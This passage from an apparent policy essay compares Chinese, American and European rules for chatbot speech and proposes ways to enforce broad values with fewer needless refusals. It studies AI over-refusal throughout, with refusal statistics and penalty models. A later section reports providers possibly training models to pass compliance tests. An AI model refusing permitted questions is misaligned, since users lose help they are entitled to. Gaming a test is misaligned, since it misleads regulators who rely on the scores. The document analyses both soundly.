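The ban also protects publishers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them, partly because the law might lead editors to avoid controversy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve a better ideological balance. Chatbots might not have the same protection. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

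The government has more freedom when it spends money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law telling officials to consider "general standards of decency" when they awarded grants to artists. It acknowledged that such wording could be too vague in a criminal law, but an artist who loses a grant can still exhibit the work. Similar reasoning supports the neutrality terms in federal AI contracts. But in a 2013 case about AIDS charities, the Court held that the government couldn't make groups adopt its view of prostitution as their own in return for funding. An agency can therefore ask for a neutral model, but it would have difficulty demanding that the vendor's public chatbot also be neutral.

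### European tests of foreseeability and proportionality

European law allows more vagueness in how a rule is worded but examines how officials apply the rule. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights said that a law must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's help if necessary. British judges had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about the drug thalidomide. The European court found the law clear enough but ruled for the newspaper because the ban was unnecessary.

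A restriction can also fail because it is unforeseeable. In 2016 a satirical Hungarian party offered an app that let voters anonymously share photographs of their ballot papers. The authorities fined the party for violating the principle that rights must be exercised in accordance with their purpose. In *Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary* (2020), the court held that the party couldn't have foreseen how officials would apply such a broad principle to a new kind of app. A chatbot provider facing a fine for harming "civic discourse" could make a similar argument.

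The EU's own charter of rights adds a requirement that restrictions be proportionate. Poland relied on the charter when it challenged a copyright law that obliges websites to make "best efforts" to keep out infringing uploads. In its 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the open wording because it left companies free to choose their methods, but said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression. European judges accept that companies will write the working rules, as companies do in China, but treat heavy overblocking as a legal defect.

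### The three systems side by side

| | China | United States (federal contracts) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the value | The Party names the values; regulators, the national standard and providers fill in the detail | The president names the principles; agencies write the contract terms | Legislators name the risks; providers assess them and the Commission judges the result |
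| Approval before launch | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion | No, but an agency chooses what to buy | No, though signatories of the AI code must report first |
| Numerical test of answers | At least 90% free of the listed risks | None | None |
| Main sanctions | Fines, suspension, removal from app stores | Loss of the contract and some removal costs | Fines of up to 6% of turnover (DSA) or the higher of 3% and €15 million (AI Act); withdrawal of a model |
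| Court review | Of a penalty, but courts can't strike down the Interim Measures | Of contract disputes and constitutional claims | Of fines and other Commission decisions |
| Declining the market | Possible for foreign firms; a domestic firm would lose its home public | Easy, since private sales continue | Possible, but costly for a global firm and very hard for a European one |

A company in the United States or Europe can argue in court about what the broad terms mean. Doing so is much harder in China, where judges work under Party leadership.

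How easily a company can leave a market depends on the company as well as the law. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China and could, at great cost, withdraw from Europe. Mistral is French, so leaving the EU would be about as hard for it as leaving China would be for Alibaba.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

One reading of this comparison is that all broad mandates work alike. Officials name a public good, companies guess what it requires, and nervous companies refuse more than they need to. The sanctions are also closer in size than they may appear. The highest DSA fine, 6% of annual turnover, equals about 22 days' revenue (0.06 × 365), so it could hurt a company roughly as much as a three-week suspension everywhere it operates.

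Court review also does little for the French voter. If ChatGPT declines her question because OpenAI's lawyers are cautious, no official has made a decision that she could challenge. Even a company that can challenge a decision may wait years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, and X appealed in February 2026, according to Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (2026). Critics quoted there say that a platform with one set of rules worldwide may tighten them for everybody to satisfy EU regulators.

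The other reading is that review and exit make the systems different in kind. X can argue that the Commission misread the law, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government has announced it will join the case. A judgment would explain the disputed duties to every other company. The fine concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so this case won't settle what "civic discourse" means. A later case could, whereas a Chinese provider may never learn which answer caused a rival's suspension.

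The trigger for a sanction matters more than its size. The DSA punishes a company for failing to assess or reduce a risk across its whole service, so one bad answer about taxes is very unlikely to bring a fine. The same answer is much more likely to lead to a sanction in China, even if the sanctions are equally large, because Article 4 of China's Interim Measures applies to individual outputs.

The 2025 study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues at The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, gives some support to each reading. It scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws protect free expression in generative AI. The United States came first with 93.8%, the EU second with 91.3%, and China last with 12.0%. The scores depend on the judgment of an organisation that campaigns for free speech, but different weights would hardly close the 79-point gap between the EU and China. Despite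 the EU's high score, the study criticised Europe's broad hate speech rules and its "poorly defined" provisions on systemic risk.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also scored eight models on their "free-speech culture", a measure that covers the developer's policies and openness as well as the model's answers. xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, at 65.2%. Mistral's model scored 45.8%, DeepSeek's 31.5% and Alibaba's 21.9%. Like the laws, most companies' policies on hate speech and disinformation were vague, including those of American companies that no law required to have them.

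But vague policies didn't always lead to refusals. The researchers gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts, 512 in all. Outright refusals had become rare since their 2024 test, although the policies were still vague. Mistral's model was among the most open in practice, despite its low overall score. Only Alibaba's model systematically refused. The researchers had accessed it through Google's cloud service, so filters on Alibaba's own servers probably weren't responsible.

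This is evidence that broad wording alone isn't enough to make a chatbot refuse. A company that writes a vague policy for itself can interpret it generously when users complain, and it has no inspector to satisfy before launch. The test took place before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and before it designated ChatGPT, so the results can't show how companies will behave once a European regulator interprets the wording.

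## Ways to enforce a broad value with fewer needless refusals

A government could keep a broad value in its law and still give providers less reason to refuse harmless questions. The main proposals deal with different causes of overcompliance, and there is little evidence yet on how any of them would work for chatbots.

### Penalties for refusing

Providers refuse too much partly because they can be punished only for answering. A penalty for needless refusals would address this. In the one-question model, an answer about ordinary politics is worth 1 to the provider and carries a 1% risk of a sanction of 200. A penalty of just over 1 for a needless refusal is enough to make the provider answer. If the sanction rises to 4,000, the penalty must exceed 39. A government that raises its fines for bad answers therefore needs to raise the penalty for needless refusals as well.

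The penalty can also be too high. With a sanction of 200, a penalty above 198 would make the provider answer even when there was a 50% chance that officials would condemn the answer. These figures apply only if officials notice every needless refusal. If they notice one in 100, the penalty has to be about 100 times as large to have the same effect.

The closest existing measure is China's rule that a chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, but the provider chooses the test questions. An inspector could instead bring 300 questions the provider hasn't seen. A model that refuses 10% of ordinary political questions would refuse about 30 of them, twice the number allowed. But an official would first have to decide that a question about a factory strike, for example, should be answered, and may not want to commit to that. Providers could also make their models deflect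 instead of refuse, so the inspector would have to check whether each reply contained the information requested.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that took stated precautions, so companies have less reason to fear punishment for mistakes that none can fully prevent. American contractors asked for limits on their liability because of the same fear. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), a draft statute that Chinese scholars proposed in June 2025, includes a safe harbour for generative AI, meant for cases where the cause of a harm is uncertain or several parties contributed to it. US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 that would shield AI developers from some liability if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers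 to list training data* (2025).

Total protection would go too far, because a provider that could never be punished would have no reason to refuse even plainly forbidden requests. The law could still require a provider to act once it knows about an illegal answer. But if any complaint counts as knowledge, the provider will probably remove lawful answers too, as websites do when they receive doubtful copyright notices.

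The choice of precautions also affects refusals. Mondaq describes a Chinese court case about an AI platform that had generated an infringing image. The platform had no channel for complaints, no warning about risks and no prominent label on its AI-generated content, so the court found that it had failed in its "reasonable duty of care". A company can take all three precautions without refusing any requests. If the law instead required a library of 10,000 blocked keywords, the company would have to block more requests to protect itself from liability.

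In China, a safe harbour would also have to cover penalties from regulators. Protection from private lawsuits would do little to reassure a provider if the CAC could still suspend its service.

### Published decisions and appeals

The same infringement case shows how published decisions can reduce uncertainty about what the law means. Before the ruling, an AI company could only guess what reasonable care required. Afterwards, its lawyers knew that having none of the three precautions was too little, though they didn't know whether all three would be enough. Later rulings could settle that, and a series of them would become case law, which lawyers use to predict how a court will decide.

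An experiment by Cui and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much past decisions might help. They gave an automatic judge notes drawn from 50 corrections by legal experts, including edge cases and cases where two criteria conflicted, and then had it assess 249 new answers. Their published error rates imply that the judge caught 18 of the 22 violations with the notes, compared with 13 without them, but also wrongly flagged seven acceptable answers instead of five. The numbers are small and the judge was a language model, but the result suggests a risk that examples teach people to recognise violations faster than they teach them to leave harmless answers alone.

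Appeals could make this imbalance worse. A company that loses its service has a strong reason to challenge the decision, but a user who can't get an answer about a strike will usually give up or look elsewhere. Courts would then publish many rulings on answers that went too far and almost none on needless refusals.

Giving users a right to challenge refusals might help. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), another draft by Chinese scholars, would require providers to tell users about a service's limitations and the remedies available to them. It would also let people demand an explanation if an AI service may significantly affect their rights or interests. A worker who needs help claiming unpaid wages might qualify, but someone curious about a strike probably wouldn't.

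Officials may resist publishing their reasons, because explaining why an answer was illegal would require them to describe the answer and would make it harder to treat the next company differently.

### Narrow lists and a single AI law

A list of prohibited outputs can clarify what words such as "harmony" cover. Narrower bans can make judges agree more often, but Chinese models still refuse to write articles in favour of government policy, even though such articles break none of the national standard's eight prohibitions. This may be partly because a provider that passes the standard's tests can still be punished under Article 4. A list can reassure companies only if officials can't punish anything outside it.

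A catch-all entry would keep such a list up to date and avoid revealing every forbidden subject, but it would bring back the uncertainty.

The model law by Zhou and colleagues also uses a "negative list", but for licensing. Presumably, AI activities on the list would need a licence and others would only need to register. This could spare many small companies an approval process, but it wouldn't define which answers are acceptable.

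Some of the same scholars, led by Zhu Yue of Tongji University, reviewed China's AI rules in the journal *Science* in October 2025. Their co-authors included people from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. The *Science* article is broadly favourable to the Chinese system but calls for a consolidated AI law that would make the rules clearer and more consistent. Cui and colleagues quote its call for regulation to be more "transparent, efficient, and workable". (Two of them, including Zhu, also wrote the *Science* article, so this is hardly independent support.)

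A single law could reduce needless refusals because many agencies can oversee generative AI. They include those responsible for the internet, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and publishing, according to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*. A provider that fears all of them may follow the strictest one. But if the new law only repeated the duty to uphold the core socialist values, the provider would still have to guess what a value such as harmony requires.

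Zhu's team also describes features of the existing system that could reduce needless refusals. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) lists three of them:

- Developers don't have to file a model that they only publish on an open platform or use for research.
- Specialised Internet Courts handle disputes about new technology.
- Companies can introduce some products gradually, as they do when they test driverless cars on roads before a full launch.

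Gradual introduction seems the most promising approach for chatbots. Suppose a new service opened to 10,000 users for three months, during which officials explained any objections and imposed no penalties for honest mistakes. The provider could try answering doubtful questions and learn from the officials' responses. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) describes some precedent in autonomous driving and financial AI, where local pilot projects developed into national standards. However, a collision in a road test is a fairly clear failure, while officials might disagree about whether an answer about a labor strike was a failure.

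An alternative to one large law is a set of small, targeted rules that regulators can refine as new risks appear. Zhang Linghan, who worked on both the *Science* article and the 2024 draft law, praises this approach in an April 2026 *China Daily* article, though she still expects China to move towards a more comprehensive framework. Targeted rules work well for products such as AI companions, but nobody has yet written one governing how a chatbot may discuss a strike.

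### Disclosing what a model withholds

Needless refusals can persist because outsiders don't see them. If a provider had to publish the subjects its model avoids, journalists and customers could object, and competitors could advertise that their models answer more.

Europe has a limited version of this in the reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice send to the AI Office. A report must cover which topics the model should refuse and how it should rank conflicting instructions, and must include the system prompt. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that it is unclear how much detail is required and which prompt a company should report if it uses several. A company could list "illegal content" as a topic to refuse and reveal almost nothing. Users can see the report only if the company publishes it.

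Some developers voluntarily disclose more. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the February 2025 version covered all the reasons the company intended its models to refuse requests. But a list of intended refusals leaves out the accidental ones. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also report how closely their models follow the published document. For example, a company could examine 10,000 refusals and publish the share that matched none of its stated reasons.

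The practice is still new. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs and identified eight open problems.

Disclosure would be hardest in China, because a provider that announced that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 protests would draw attention to them. The authorities might accept a more limited disclosure, such as a message that a legal restriction had blocked the answer. Users would then know that the service wasn't faulty, but not whether the law really required the block.

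### When providers train to the test

Most of these remedies replace a value with something easier to measure, such as a refusal rate or a completed checklist. A company can then improve its score without doing better at what the lawmaker wanted, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

Cui and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model complied with Chinese content requirements in 86.4% of its answers, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.2%. But when the researchers gave the models the full text of China's constitution and tested whether they could apply its principles to particular situations, Gemini succeeded 98% of the time and the DeepSeek model 30%. A refusal didn't count as success.

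Across ten models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.69, so compliance accounted for only about 47% of the variation in scores for applying the principles (0.69² ≈ 0.47). This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model to pass a test, since a small model may simply struggle with a long legal document. But a regulator who looked only at compliance would have rated the two models about equally.

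Published questions make the problem worse. Most of the questions in the study came from a test set that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute had put online, where any developer could train on it. A regulator can keep its questions secret, but then a company that fails may not know what to fix, which was one of the problems with the American procurement drafts. As a compromise, the regulator could write new questions for each round and publish the old ones with the official verdicts, as examination boards do with past papers. The published verdicts would also serve as precedents for later decisions.

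A second measure, such as China's cap on refusals, can limit the needless refusals that the first encourages. A model can still pass both by giving bland answers, so the regulator would need a third measure for usefulness. Each new measure also gives companies another target to train for.

### Broad values that developers choose

Some companies adopt broad values without any law requiring them to. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of its detailed guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. If a few broad values work for a chatbot, a legislator might hope they would work for a provider too.

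The change was limited. Most of the retired guidance was about style, and the firm safety boundaries remain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions much the same. He disputes the label "style" because the deletions included sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. He notes that the five values often conflict. OpenAI combines these broad values with fixed rules for the most dangerous cases.

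It also includes worked examples. In one, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should describe the views of both supporters and critics, because the earlier remark wasn't a request for a partisan answer. Examples like this serve some of the same purpose as published decisions, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

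OpenAI's reasoning applies to law when an honest mistake leads to correction. If a model misreads "care", OpenAI can retrain it or rewrite the document without a penalty that would make the model refuse more often. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people, compared their views with its Model Spec and revised parts of the document in response to disagreements. A law could work similarly if officials explained their objections, gave companies time to correct faults and treated needless refusals as faults too. American federal contracts already give vendors time to fix a violation before they lose the contract.

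This reasoning fails when the officials who set the value also punish mistakes without explaining them. A provider that has to guess what they mean by "harmony" is safer refusing. More capable models only partly solve this. They can distinguish a history student from someone recruiting for a riot, which avoids refusals caused by misunderstanding the question, but they can't predict an official's decision when the officials themselves disagree.

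The same company can face both situations. OpenAI writes its own five values, but the updated Model Spec lists violations of applicable law among the concerns of its highest-ranking rules. If a country where ChatGPT operates passes a vague law with heavy penalties, OpenAI will have to decide how cautiously to read it, and its model will follow that reading.

There is no evidence yet on whether the reorganised document reduces needless refusals. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't fully reflect the document. The company is still exploring how to train models on the values and plans to share results later. A useful test would compare how often models trained on the old and new documents refuse the same harmless political questions, both in a country that punishes bad answers and in one that doesn't.
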